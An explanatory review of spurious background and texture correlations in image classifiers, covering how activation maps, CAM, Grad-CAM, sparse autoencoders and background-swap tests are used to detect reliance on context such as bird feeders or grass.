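# Spurious background correlations in the features of vision models

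## What makes a visual feature spurious?

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "hummingbird" or "freight car", from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants engineers fit to a large set of labelled examples. The usual version of ImageNet, the best-known set, has 1,000 classes and about 1,300 training photographs for each. The photographs also show the labelled object's surroundings. Cows mostly stand on grass and hummingbirds often hover at feeders, so a network can fit the examples well by treating grass as a sign of cows and a feeder as a sign of hummingbirds. Researchers call such signs spurious. A classifier that depends on them can mislabel a photograph of an empty feeder or a cow on a beach.

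### From image to logit

A network works through an image in layers, each of which computes new numbers from those of the layer before. The last layer before the class scores is the penultimate layer, and each number in it is a feature: a quantity that rises when certain things are present in the image. ResNet-50, a convolutional network (one that slides small filters over the image) common in this research, has 2,048 of them. Write φⱼ(x) for the value of feature j on image x. Each class k has a weight wₖⱼ for every feature and a constant bₖ, and the raw score of the class, its logit, is a weighted sum:

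fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

The classifier converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one and returns the class with the highest probability. Vision transformers, which cut the image into small squares and process them together, usually end in the same weighted sum. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) treats each class's row of weights as a prototype of that class in both kinds of network.

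The product wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) is how much feature j adds to the logit of class k on this image. In an invented example, "hummingbird" has a weight of 2 on a feature for long thin bills and 1.5 on a feature for red plastic feeders. In a photograph where the bill feature has a value of 3 and the feeder feature has a value of 4, each adds 6, for a total of 12. Without the bird, the feeder feature still adds 6. If no other class has a higher logit, an ordinary classifier still predicts "hummingbird", because it has no option for "none of these".

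Training repeatedly compares the network's probabilities with the correct labels and adjusts every weight to make the correct label more probable. If a feature tends to be higher on hummingbird photographs than on others, a positive weight on it reduces the error, whether the feature responds to the bird, the feeder or something else. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) traces many failures to this property of training. In one of its examples, a network described a lush hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

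### The cue and the feature

In the literature, "spurious feature" can mean either an object in the photograph, such as a bird feeder, or the number inside the network that goes up when a feeder appears. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) calls the first a "visual attribute" and the second a "neural feature", whereas *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses "feature" for the feeder itself. It is clearer to call the visible thing a cue and to reserve "feature" for the quantity in the network. A cue can appear in thousands of training photographs and do no harm to a network if none of the network's features respond to it. A single feature may also respond to several cues at once.

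A feature is spurious only in relation to a class, so the same neuron can be spurious for one class and not for another. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds to flowers. For the class "daisy", the flower is the object, but for "monarch butterfly" it is what the object is sitting on. Likewise, water belongs to the class "lakeshore" but not to "otter".

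### Two definitions

Singla and Feizi define a core cue as one that is always part of the object, and a spurious cue as one that tends to occur with the object without being part of it. The definition concerns objects and photographs, not networks. The researchers first told crowd workers that a cue was spurious if one could remove it without changing the label, but the workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable as a dog. Asking whether the cue is part of the object fixed this problem. The final instructions gave a cougar's nose as an example of a cue that is part of the object, and the wires in front of a cougar, the graffiti on a freight car and the baby in a bassinet as examples of cues that are not.

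They also offer a more formal version, a three-variable diagram in which the label and the spurious cues are independent once the core cues are known. If you already know everything about the duck, knowing about the water doesn't help you predict the label. Singla and Feizi call the diagram incomplete because there may be other confounding factors. It also assumes that the core cues are visible, which they may not be if the photograph is blurred or the object is half hidden.

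Neuhaus and colleagues build their definition in three steps and introduce a network in the second. Let Cₖ be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and let S be the set of all images that contain a given cue, such as a bird feeder.

- The cue is *correlated* with the class if some images show both and some show the cue without the object, so that Cₖ ∩ S and S ∖ Cₖ both have members. In words they add that the two should occur together frequently.
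- It becomes *spurious* when a classifier picks it up as a sign of the class.
- It is *harmful* when the cue alone, with no object of the class in the image, is enough to make the classifier choose that class.

The set condition is very loose if taken literally. Beaks appear on hummingbirds and many other birds, so a beak counts as correlated with "hummingbird" just as a feeder does. In practice, beaks are excluded because the people who label the cues look for an object that does not belong to the class, which is Singla and Feizi's criterion again. The last step is the real addition. A feeder that somewhat raises the network's confidence when a hummingbird is already in view is spurious but perhaps harmless, and Neuhaus and colleagues note that people also use context this way. But if a feeder alone makes the network predict "hummingbird", one can demonstrate the defect with a single photograph.

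Other papers define these terms differently. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the field, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Such attributes predict the label well in the training set, so the definition only makes sense if it refers to data beyond that set. Murali and colleagues use "harmful" in a second sense, for a spurious feature that is easier to learn than the core one. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) adopts that sense, and also reports that small amounts of bias in the training data improved accuracy on an unbiased test set.

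### Two ways to do harm

Neuhaus and colleagues describe two patterns of harm, one of which they call spurious class extension. For example, a feeder is visible in 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and another 15% show part of one. This kind of feeder appears in the training set only under the label "hummingbird", so no training example reduces the weight the classifier gives it. The classifier then predicts "hummingbird" on Cₖ ∪ S, the images that contain a hummingbird or a feeder, instead of only on images of the birds.

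The other pattern is a spurious shared feature, a cue that appears in two classes but is more common in one. Fireboats spray jets of water, which also appear in photographs of fountains. More of the training images with a jet are labeled "fireboat", so the classifier associates the jet with fireboats and labels many fountains as fireboats. The jet causes the classifier to mislabel images from another class, whereas the feeder mostly causes it to mislabel images that belong to none of the classes.

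A spurious feature can outweigh the correct object even when that object is in plain view. Parts of a hummingbird feeder imitate flowers, and flowers also appear with bees, which have their own ImageNet class. Neuhaus and colleagues show photographs of bees on a feeder, and classifiers label these photographs "hummingbird".

### Backgrounds, textures and watermarks

Three kinds of cue come up again and again in this research, and they stand in different relations to the object.

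A watermark is text or a logo that a photographer or agency lays over a picture. It is not part of the object or the scene, so if it predicts a label, that is because of how somebody collected the data. Geirhos and colleagues recount a similar, well-known medical case. A network trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan. The token identified the hospital, and the hospital's pneumonia rate was a fair predictor of the diagnosis. The network did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

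Texture is harder to classify because it may well be part of the object. When workers in Singla and Feizi's study judged a feature that responded to the feathers of a ruffed grouse, all of them called it part of the bird. Yet Geirhos and colleagues treat reliance on texture as a shortcut. Their example is a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin, which standard networks label "elephant". Elephant skin is part of an elephant, so it is a core cue for that class, but the networks go wrong by relying on it and not using the cat's outline. So a network can make mistakes by relying too heavily on a core cue, as well as by relying on a spurious one.

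Backgrounds are the most contested of the three. Grass is not part of a cow, but cows live on grass in the world as well as in the dataset. Bersch and colleagues found that when the object is removed from an image, classifiers tend to guess either the right class or a visually similar one. Backgrounds therefore carry information about the object's class, but this does not settle whether a classifier should use it.

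### Hard cases

The water behind a drake (a male duck) is spurious under Singla and Feizi's definition because water is not part of a duck. They also found that a standard ResNet-50 relies on the water, because adding noise to it reduced the network's accuracy on drakes far more than adding noise to the bird's head. This reliance makes the water spurious in Neuhaus and colleagues' sense too. The result does not show that the reliance is harmful. Testing that would require showing the network an empty pond and checking whether it predicts "drake". A bird-watcher who saw a distant brown shape on a lake would also think of ducks, and would be right to use the water as a clue.

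Fingers in photographs of the class "band aid" are harder to dismiss as spurious. A finger is not part of a band aid, but band aids are made to be worn on skin, and a beige strip is easier to identify on a finger than on a table. However, bare fingers are far more common than bandaged ones, so a classifier that relied on the finger alone would be wrong most of the time.

Singla and Feizi examined the five features that contribute most to each of 232 classes, and the workers judged all five to be spurious for seat belt, miniskirt and space bar. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* (2023), which uses the same labels, lists the cues for seat belt as passenger, window, sunglasses and van. People rarely photograph a seat belt without a car interior around it. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) count 15 such classes in all of ImageNet and find that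 their objects are mostly small or off-centre and often appear with something larger and more detailed. For example, a space bar is a plain strip beneath rows of keys.

The car seat is a hard case for both definitions. A belt is bolted to the car around the seat, so where the belt ends is a matter of choice. And if every seat in the world had a belt in view, S ∖ Cₖ would be empty and the seat would be a perfectly reliable sign of a belt. Neuhaus and colleagues' first condition would then not count the seat as merely correlated, but Singla and Feizi would still call it spurious. The first condition also has to refer to all images, not just the training set. No hummingbird feeder appears outside the hummingbird class in ImageNet's training images, so a strict reading confined to those images would not count the feeder as spurious.

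### When context is evidence, and who decides

Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, object to calling frequent backgrounds spurious, because some objects are nearly impossible to identify without their surroundings. In one of their examples, CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions, labels a tight crop of a car "plug" but recognises the car in the full photograph. Context can also lead to mistakes. In another example, CLIP identifies an apple from the crop with 99% confidence but calls the full picture a tennis ball. They also show a cheetah in South Africa after a snowfall, which someone relying on the snow might mistake for a snow leopard.

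Khani and Liang (2020) show in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that removing spurious information can lower accuracy, and by very different amounts for different groups in the data. When the core cues are noisy, even the best possible model needs the spurious ones too. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) therefore looks for safe ways to use unstable cues such as colour alongside stable ones such as shape.

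A reasonable working rule is that context counts as evidence if it still appears with the object wherever the classifier will be used and does not override a clear view of something else. Whether context meets these conditions depends on the use, so snow can be good evidence in a ski resort's photo archive but poor evidence in a wildlife survey.

People therefore have to decide which correlations count as spurious. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, read 287 papers to see how researchers justify the term. In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but only 12 of the papers gave a causal justification. The most common reason, given in 126 papers, was that the correlation does not hold in new data. Another 104 cited relevance to the task, 80 cited potential harm, and 53 cited what a human would use. Many papers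 gave more than one reason. The hospital token is spurious by all four of these criteria, which may be why it is cited so often. Grass behind a cow is less clear-cut, because it is relevant under some interpretations of the task and humans do use it.

Bell and Wang particularly criticize the assumption that the background is irrelevant. They point to an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, in which an angler holds up the catch. ImageNet has classes for "sturgeon" and "scuba diver" but none for "angler" or "person", so the angler, who fills much of the frame, is spurious by default. With a different list of labels, the angler would be the object. The people who chose ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore partly decided which features are spurious, and the crowd workers and researchers who judged the cues decided the rest.

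### Why test accuracy does not show the problem

The standard check on a classifier is its accuracy on test images it was not trained on. Usually the training and test images come from a single collection that has been split at random, so any accidental correlation in one set also appears in the other. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that sorts stars from moons. In its training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the stars and moons swapped positions, its accuracy fell to chance because it had been using location. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all give correct answers on images like those in the training set, so accuracy on such images can't show which of them a network uses.

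A high score on ImageNet can even hide the fact that the object is missing from some images. Standard preprocessing crops the edges of test images, and Moayeri, Singla and Feizi found that this sometimes removes an off-centre object completely. Neuhaus and colleagues mention hockey pucks and balance beams as classes where this happens often. If a classifier still predicts "puck" from the ice and the players, the prediction counts as correct.

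A test set can reveal one of the two kinds of harm better than the other. ImageNet has a class for fountains, so mistaking a fountain for a fireboat counts as an error, although the error rate doesn't show that water is the reason. Empty bird feeders belong to none of the 1,000 classes, so ImageNet's test set can't show whether the classifier mislabels them. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that this kind of class extension will probably go unnoticed until the classifier is in use.

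## How are activation maps and top-activating images made and read?

Researchers examine a classifier's features one at a time to learn which cues it relies on, because test accuracy does not show this. For each feature, they collect its top-activating images, the photographs on which it has its highest values, and lay a heatmap over each to show where the feature is active. Then they look for something the bright regions have in common, such as a feeder or a strip of grass, and take it to be the cue the feature responds to.

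### From a grid to a heatmap

A convolutional filter produces one number at each position in the image, so in the last convolutional layer every feature is still a small grid of numbers. For an image of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, ResNet-50 has 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide. The network then takes the mean of each grid, a step called global average pooling, and these means are the features of the penultimate layer. If Aⱼ(p) is the value of feature j in cell p and Z is the number of cells, then

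φⱼ(x) = (1/Z) Σₚ Aⱼ(p)

Singla and Feizi make their activation maps from the grid because the mean doesn't record location. They rescale the grid's values to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the photograph and overlay it in colour, with the highest values in red. The map can look smooth, but it comes from only 49 values, so it can't separate a bird's bill from the feeder port it is touching.

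Without an activation map, it is often unclear which part of a photograph activates a neuron. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) shows a neuron whose cue, judging from its top-activating images alone, could be the sky, the water or the ground, but the heatmaps highlight the ground.

### Class activation mapping

An activation map covers one feature, whereas the logit of a class depends on all of them. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, combine the grids into a single map for the class. To derive it, put the mean above into the formula for the logit and swap the order of the two sums:

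fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ (1/Z) Σₚ Aⱼ(p) + bₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ Mₖ(p) + bₖ, where Mₖ(p) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ Aⱼ(p)

The class activation map (CAM), Mₖ, is the sum of the grids weighted by the class's weights. Its mean plus the constant bₖ is exactly the logit, so each cell contributes a definite amount to the score. Despite its name, a CAM is an attribution map, because it shows contributions to an output rather than the activity of one feature.

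The map for an image changes with the class. For one photograph of a domed building, Zhou and colleagues found that the map for "dome" covered the round upper part, while the map for "palace" covered the flat part below. In images of barbells, the map for "barbell" covered the weight plates.

### A worked example

Suppose the last grid has only nine cells and the photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder. One feature responds to the bird's head and another to the feeder.

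| | Head feature | Feeder feature | CAM for "hummingbird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row of cells | 9, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 13.5, 0, 0 |
| Middle row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 6 |
| Bottom row | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 6 | 0, 6, 6 |
| Mean | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Class weight | 1.5 | 1 | |
| Added to the logit | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

The head feature has a higher peak than the feeder feature, 9 versus 6, but the feeder feature adds more to the logit because it is active in three cells. The CAM also peaks on the head, at 13.5, but the three feeder cells account for 18 of its total of 31.5. Someone who looked only at the brightest spot would conclude that the classifier relied mostly on the bird.

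Rescaling each map separately makes the comparison harder still. Dividing the head grid by 9 and the feeder grid by 6 gives both a peak of 1, so both maps have fully red cells. The feeder's red area is larger, but its colour no longer shows how strong the activation was. If the feeder cells had a value of 0.6 instead of 6, the map would look the same, but the feature would add only 0.2 to the logit. Activation maps also leave out the class weight, so a feature with a weight of zero can have a map as vivid as the head's. To compare two features, a reader needs to see their contributions to the logit beside the maps.

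Rescaling can also hide a feature that is active everywhere. If eight cells have a value of 5 and the ninth has 6, rescaling the lowest value to 0 leaves one bright cell on a blank background, even though the eight blank cells account for 40 of the 46 units of total activation.

The choice of cutoff causes a similar problem. Zhou and colleagues draw a box from a map by keeping the cells above 20% of the peak and enclosing the largest connected region. In the example, that cutoff is 2.7 and the box includes the feeder, but a cutoff at half the peak would leave only the head.

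The same arithmetic affects which features people inspect. Zhou and colleagues rank the features of a class by weight alone, which would rank the head first. Singla and Feizi multiply the weight by the feature's average value on images that the network assigns to the class. If this photograph were typical, their method would rank the feeder first.

### Grad-CAM

CAM only works if the network averages its grids and then takes one weighted sum. Zhou and colleagues had to remove layers from several networks and retrain them, usually at a cost of one or two percentage points of accuracy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid this by estimating the weights from gradients. The gradient of the logit with respect to one cell is the rate at which the logit changes when that cell's value rises slightly. Grad-CAM averages these rates over the grid to get a weight for each feature,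 adds up the weighted grids and sets negative results to zero:

αₖⱼ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂fₖ/∂Aⱼ(p)

Lₖ(p) = max(0, Σⱼ αₖⱼ Aⱼ(p))

In the hummingbird example, raising one cell of the head grid by 1 raises the mean by 1/9 and the logit by 1.5/9. Grad-CAM's weights for the head and the feeder are therefore one ninth of their class weights. The Grad-CAM map is the CAM divided by nine, and rescaling removes the difference. In networks with more layers after the grid, the gradients describe only small changes around the current image, so the cells no longer add up to the logit.

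Grad-CAM sets negative values in its map to zero, which removes regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps without this step sometimes highlighted more than the class and located objects less well. Because of this step, however, a Grad-CAM map can't show that a cue lowered the class score.

For a photograph of a dog and a cat, earlier gradient methods gave almost the same picture for both classes, while Grad-CAM highlighted a different animal for each. Grad-CAM also located objects about as well as CAM. On ImageNet, 46.4% of images had no correct box among the five best guesses with Grad-CAM, compared with 45.1% with CAM, but the network that CAM required made about three percentage points more classification errors. The localization scores measure how well a map finds the labelled object, not how well it reveals reliance on something else.

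Grad-CAM can use any differentiable quantity in place of the logit, including the value of a feature. Neuhaus and colleagues apply it to their features because each one is a weighted combination of many neurons and so has no single grid of its own.

### Which images to show

Researchers also have to decide which set of images to search for the top-activating ones. For example, Moayeri and colleagues studied a neuron that responds to flowers. In a search of all of ImageNet, its strongest images might all be close-ups of daisies, and researchers would not learn that the neuron also matters for "monarch butterfly". If they ranked only the monarch photographs, the top images would show the flowers under the butterflies.

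Singla and Feizi, like Neuhaus and colleagues, search within a class for this reason. But a search within one class doesn't show how the feature responds to other classes. By comparing classes, Singla and Feizi found that the classes for titi monkeys and juncos (small birds) shared a feature for tree branches. Nearly every image in a class also contains the object, so the images alone do little to show whether the feature responds to the object or the cue. And there will always be five top-activating images, even if the feature is barely active in any of them.

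A class can mean the images people labelled with it or the images the network assigns to it. Singla and Feizi used the network's predictions to choose the five images they showed to workers, and labels to choose a larger set of 65 for each feature. Choosing by label excludes a picture of an empty feeder that the network mistakes for a hummingbird, which might be the most informative picture.

Ranking the images requires reducing each grid to a single number. The mean is the natural choice in a network with average pooling, because it is the quantity that enters the logit, but it favours cues that cover a large area. Like most recent work, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) rank by the mean in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, which studies a network that divides each image into 4,096 positions. Suppose a watermark gives a value of 10 at 20 of those positions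 and 0 elsewhere. The mean is about 0.05, so an image with a faint texture of 0.1 everywhere would rank higher. Ranking by the maximum would reverse the order, but it would also let a single odd patch put an image at the top.

Most of these studies show five or six images per feature. Four of the 14 machine learning practitioners whom Singla and colleagues interviewed at Microsoft could not describe one of the features they saw and wanted more than five examples. To test whether five images are representative, Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers the five highest-activating and five lowest-activating of the 65 images for each of 160 spurious features, with heatmaps. For 152 of the features, most workers said the heatmaps focused on the same thing in both sets. This supports extending a label from five images to 65 within one class, but the 65 are the top 5% of the class, and the test did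 not cover weaker activations.

Some researchers rank patches instead of whole images. For each feature, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) shows the 50 patches that activate it most strongly and the photographs they were cut from. A patch shows directly what the feature responds to, but the reader needs the full photograph to tell whether a grey strip is a runway, a wing or the sky. Several of the 50 patches can come from the same photograph.

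Ferrando and colleagues asked a language model to describe features from images with the active region marked in one of two ways. They either masked the rest of the image in black or laid a heatmap over the full image. They then generated new images from each description and checked how often these activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the image encoder of Gemma 3, Google's open model, this happened 79% of the time with heatmaps and 72% with masks, but the descriptions from masks matched the active regions slightly better. For a second encoder, the two methods scored almost the same on the generated images. Neither method is clearly better, but a heatmap leaves the whole scene visible, so a reader may describe the wrong part of it.

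### Altering an image to raise a feature

A heatmap can't show which of two overlapping things a feature responds to. In one of Singla and Feizi's examples, a cougar stands behind wires and the feature's heatmap covers both. To find out which the feature responds to, they altered the photograph with a procedure called a feature attack, which calculates how to change each pixel slightly to increase the feature's activation, makes those changes, and repeats. After 25 rounds the wires had become more prominent, so they concluded that the feature responds to wires. In another example, from Singla and colleagues, the heatmaps covered a monkey's body in one photograph, its tail in another and its face in a third. The attack amplified the limbs and tail.

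Feature visualisation is the same procedure with random noise or a plain grey image as the starting point x₀. It looks for the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that raises the feature most:

x* = x₀ + argmax φⱼ(x₀ + δ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, explain the advantage of optimizing an image over looking at photographs. A feature for hummingbirds and a feature for feeders could have the same top-activating photographs, because hummingbirds and feeders appear together. A grey starting image contains neither, so whatever emerges during optimization is there because it raises the feature's activation. Neuhaus and colleagues optimized a grey image for 200 steps to activate one of their hummingbird features, and the result showed a feeder with no bird.

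The procedure mostly produces noise on an ordinary network. Olah and colleagues describe several remedies, such as blurring or randomly shifting the image between steps, or restricting the search to images that a second network rates as realistic. But a stronger restriction makes it harder to tell which parts of the picture come from the network under study and which come from the restriction.

Adversarially robust models need no such remedies. Engineers train them on the worst small change to each image instead of the image itself. If θ stands for the network's weights and ρ for the size of change that the network should resist, training looks for

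min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of loss(x + δ, y) ]

In an ordinary network, image changes too faint for a person to see can greatly alter a feature's activation. The procedure changes the image in the direction that raises the activation fastest, so it finds these faint changes first. Robust training penalises the network for reacting to them, and afterwards the activation rises substantially only if the image changes visibly.

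In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues altered a photograph to make its penultimate features match those of an unrelated one. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered photograph still looked like the original. With a robust ResNet-50, the features did not come close to matching until the alteration was much larger than any used in training, and by then the photograph resembled the second one. When they maximised single features of the robust network, different starting images developed the same recognisable pattern, which also appeared in the feature's top-activating test images. They could add stripes to an arbitrary photograph by maximising a stripe feature and stopping as soon as it exceeded all the others. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) reports the same contrast between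 standard and robust networks, and finds that a form of robust training that needs less computation is enough to produce it.

Few people deploy robust models, which are less accurate on normal images. Singla and colleagues accept that when they use a robust model to study a different network, the robust model's features describe the data and not necessarily that network. Neuhaus and colleagues limited the change to 30, where Singla and Feizi had used 500, because attacks on individual neurons tend to raise the feature's activation too much.

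A single visualisation also shows only one of the things a feature responds to. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose visualisation looked like the top of a dog's head, with both eyes. When they generated several visualisations that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all showed fur. The photographs that most activated the neuron confirmed this, including one of a spoon with the colour and texture of dog fur.

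Crowd workers mostly prefer heatmaps. Of the 5,971 answers Singla and colleagues collected about which view was most useful, 43% named the heatmap alone, 18% the attack alone, and 32% both together. In Singla and Feizi's later study, workers mentioned the heatmaps more than 1,200 times in their written reasons and the attacks only 29 times, but the instructions had told them to use the attack only if the heatmap was unclear. These results measure which view workers found helpful, not whether they identified the right cue.

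### Why sparse autoencoders replaced single neurons

Maps and example images are easiest to read when each feature responds to one kind of thing, but many neurons respond to several. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to the faces of cats and foxes and also to the bodies of cars, and some of the Microsoft practitioners struggled with a feature that combined sky and wires. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents each concept as a direction in activation space, and every neuron contributes to many directions.

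*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes this mixing as worse in vision transformers than in convolutional networks. In a vision transformer, each small square of the image has its own vector, called a patch token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate directions from these vectors. It is a small second network that rewrites each vector x as a short list of active entries, called latents, from a large dictionary. In the widely used TopK version it computes

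z = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Here z holds the values of all the latents, and there are usually several times as many latents as numbers in x. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 2 the list (0.3, 5, 1, 4, 0.2) becomes (0, 5, 0, 4, 0). The second line rebuilds the vector by multiplying each active latent's direction, a column of W_dec, by the latent's value and adding up the results. Training uses no labels and adjusts the two matrices and b to make x̂ as close to x as possible. Because only k latents can be active for each token, the SAE reconstructs x best if each latent stands for something that recurs across many images. In older versions, training penalizes the total size of z instead of fixing k.

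*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* provides the best direct evidence that latents are easier to read than neurons. In a blind test, the researchers mixed 640 displays of latents and neurons for each layer and rated whether each had a clear interpretation. Sixteen people from outside the field did the same. Both groups rated the latents higher in every layer, though both found the middle layers harder to interpret than the early and late ones. The ratings measure whether a person can find a pattern in the images, but a clear pattern may not be the one the latent responds to.

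Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, used a test that doesn't depend on human judgement. They looked for latents that respond to nearly all the ImageNet classes in a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no other classes. They found 479 among 491,520 latents and none among the 61,440 original neurons, where the same rate would have produced about 60.

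### Maps from patch tokens

To map a latent, researchers run every patch token of an image through the SAE and place the latent's value for each token at the position of its patch. The resulting grid of values zᵢ(p), for latent i at patch p, has the same role as Aⱼ(p) in a convolutional network, but it can be much finer. For example, the 4,096 tokens of Gemma 3's encoder form a 64 by 64 grid.

A blank cell in such a map means something different from one in a neuron's activation map, because TopK sets a latent to zero wherever k others are stronger. A latent for grass can therefore be zero on a grassy patch that also contains a hoof, a fence and a shadow. The SAEs in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) account for at most 81% of the variation in the activations, so a cue in the remainder would have no latent and appear in no map. Most latents in that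 study also respond very rarely, by design, so a search for top-activating images needs a large collection to find good examples.

A latent's map is also less closely tied to the class score than a CAM is. The cells of a CAM add up to the logit, but many vision transformers predict from a separate vector, the class token, which gathers information from the patches over many layers. A latent can therefore have a bright map on the background and contribute nothing to the prediction. Olson and colleagues train their SAEs on the class token itself, which is closer to the output. Each image has only one class token, so these latents have no patch values to map, and the researchers use an attribution map for the latent's activation instead.

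In 2025 and 2026, most researchers still start with top-activating images and add more context. The blind-test paper reports that latents were considerably easier to interpret when the strongest patch and the strongest class were shown next to the images, and its team labelled about 6,600 latents by hand this way. In Sharma's study of aircraft, 78% of the top patches for a latent that responds to the cockpits of old warplanes came from one class, the DHC-1. Another latent responds mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines. Someone who saw only its top patches might call it a landing-gear detector, but all of those patches show Boeing 737s.

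Researchers increasingly intervene on latents as well. Sharma sets a latent to zero, either in its strongest cell or in all 49, then rebuilds the activations and measures the change in the logit, using a random latent as a control. Ferrando and colleagues add a latent's direction to the activations of a blank white image and prompt a language model to describe the result. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) changes a latent in the patch tokens and uses a decoder to turn the altered tokens into a picture. This serves the same purpose as a feature attack but doesn't search for pixel changes, so it can avoid the noise that feature attacks produce on ordinary networks. The decoder can't work from the class token, so the method needs a separate attribution step to link the patch latents to the latents that affect the prediction.

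## How much do vision models depend on backgrounds and textures?

The simplest way to find out whether a classifier relies on a cue is to change the cue and see whether the prediction changes. The test requires no access to the network's features, so researchers can run it on very different models.

### Swapping backgrounds

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, and separated each object from its background. In one version of the test images, they covered the place where the object was with strips of the surrounding scene. In a second, they pasted the object onto a background from another photograph in the same group, and in a third, onto a background from a random group.

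The main measure is the background gap, the difference in accuracy between same-group and random-group backgrounds. Cutting out an object leaves rough edges and traces of the old scene, which would make a comparison with the original photographs unfair. Both pasted versions have these flaws, so the flaws largely cancel out. The results for two ResNet-50 networks were:

| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups |
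|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |
| Object on a same-group background | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a random-group background | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background gap | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

Guessing among nine groups would give 11% accuracy. The two networks did almost equally well on random backgrounds, but the one trained on nine groups gained more from a suitable background, so its gap was larger. Xiao and colleagues could not fully explain this difference. Training on finer classes narrowed the gap by only about two points, and training on more images hardly changed it.

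Networks trained only on backgrounds still labelled 40–50% of the original photographs correctly. However, the area covering the object in background-only images also reveals the object's size. A network trained only on objects against black scored about 23% on these images, roughly twice the rate of guessing.

For 87.5% of objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network choose the background's group instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because they searched for the most misleading background for each object. Even the most effective insect background made the network answer "insect" for only 52% of non-insect objects.

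They also report that classifiers need the background for about 35% of images, meaning that the network labels the full photograph correctly but fails when the object is on a random background. Some of these failures probably have other causes. In the table, the network trained on nine groups loses 6.4 points even when the object moves to another background from its own group. A random background can also mislead the network, not just remove useful information.

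### Adding noise to the object or the background

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) added random noise to either the object or the background of an image. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, including birds, ships and trucks. They fitted a new final layer to each network, after which all the networks had at least 90% accuracy on clean images.

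Let a_fg be the accuracy with noise on the foreground (the object), a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā the mean of the two. Relative foreground sensitivity is

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

RFS runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. The denominator is the largest gap possible at the network's average accuracy. Suppose one network scores 60% with noise on the object and 80% with noise on the background, and a second network scores 90% and 94%. The first gap is five times as large as the second, but the RFS values are 0.33 and 0.25, because the second network's high average accuracy allows only a small gap.

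Networks were usually more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background. But adversarially robust ResNets had the lowest relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) of any type tested, far below that of standard ResNets, and the size of the image changes used in their training made little difference. Moayeri and colleagues found this surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to adversarial vulnerability. The noise test isn't the only evidence, since the robust networks also lost much of their accuracy when plain grey replaced the background. Xiao and colleagues had likewise found that robust training did not narrow the background gap.

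This matters for research that visualises the features of robust networks, because those networks may rely on backgrounds more than standard ones do.

Contrastive training, in which a network learns to match two views of an image or an image and its caption, also lowered RFS. Vision transformers shifted their sensitivity towards the object as noise increased, while ResNets mostly did not. Sensitivity also depended heavily on the class, and many networks were more sensitive to the background than to the object in photographs of ships and birds.

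However, a drop in score caused by noise can be hard to interpret. If noise on the water lowers the score for "ship", the network may have been using the water, or the noise beside the hull may have disturbed how it processes the hull. Swapping the background for another natural scene avoids some of this ambiguity, but requires cutting out the object.

### A cat in elephant skin

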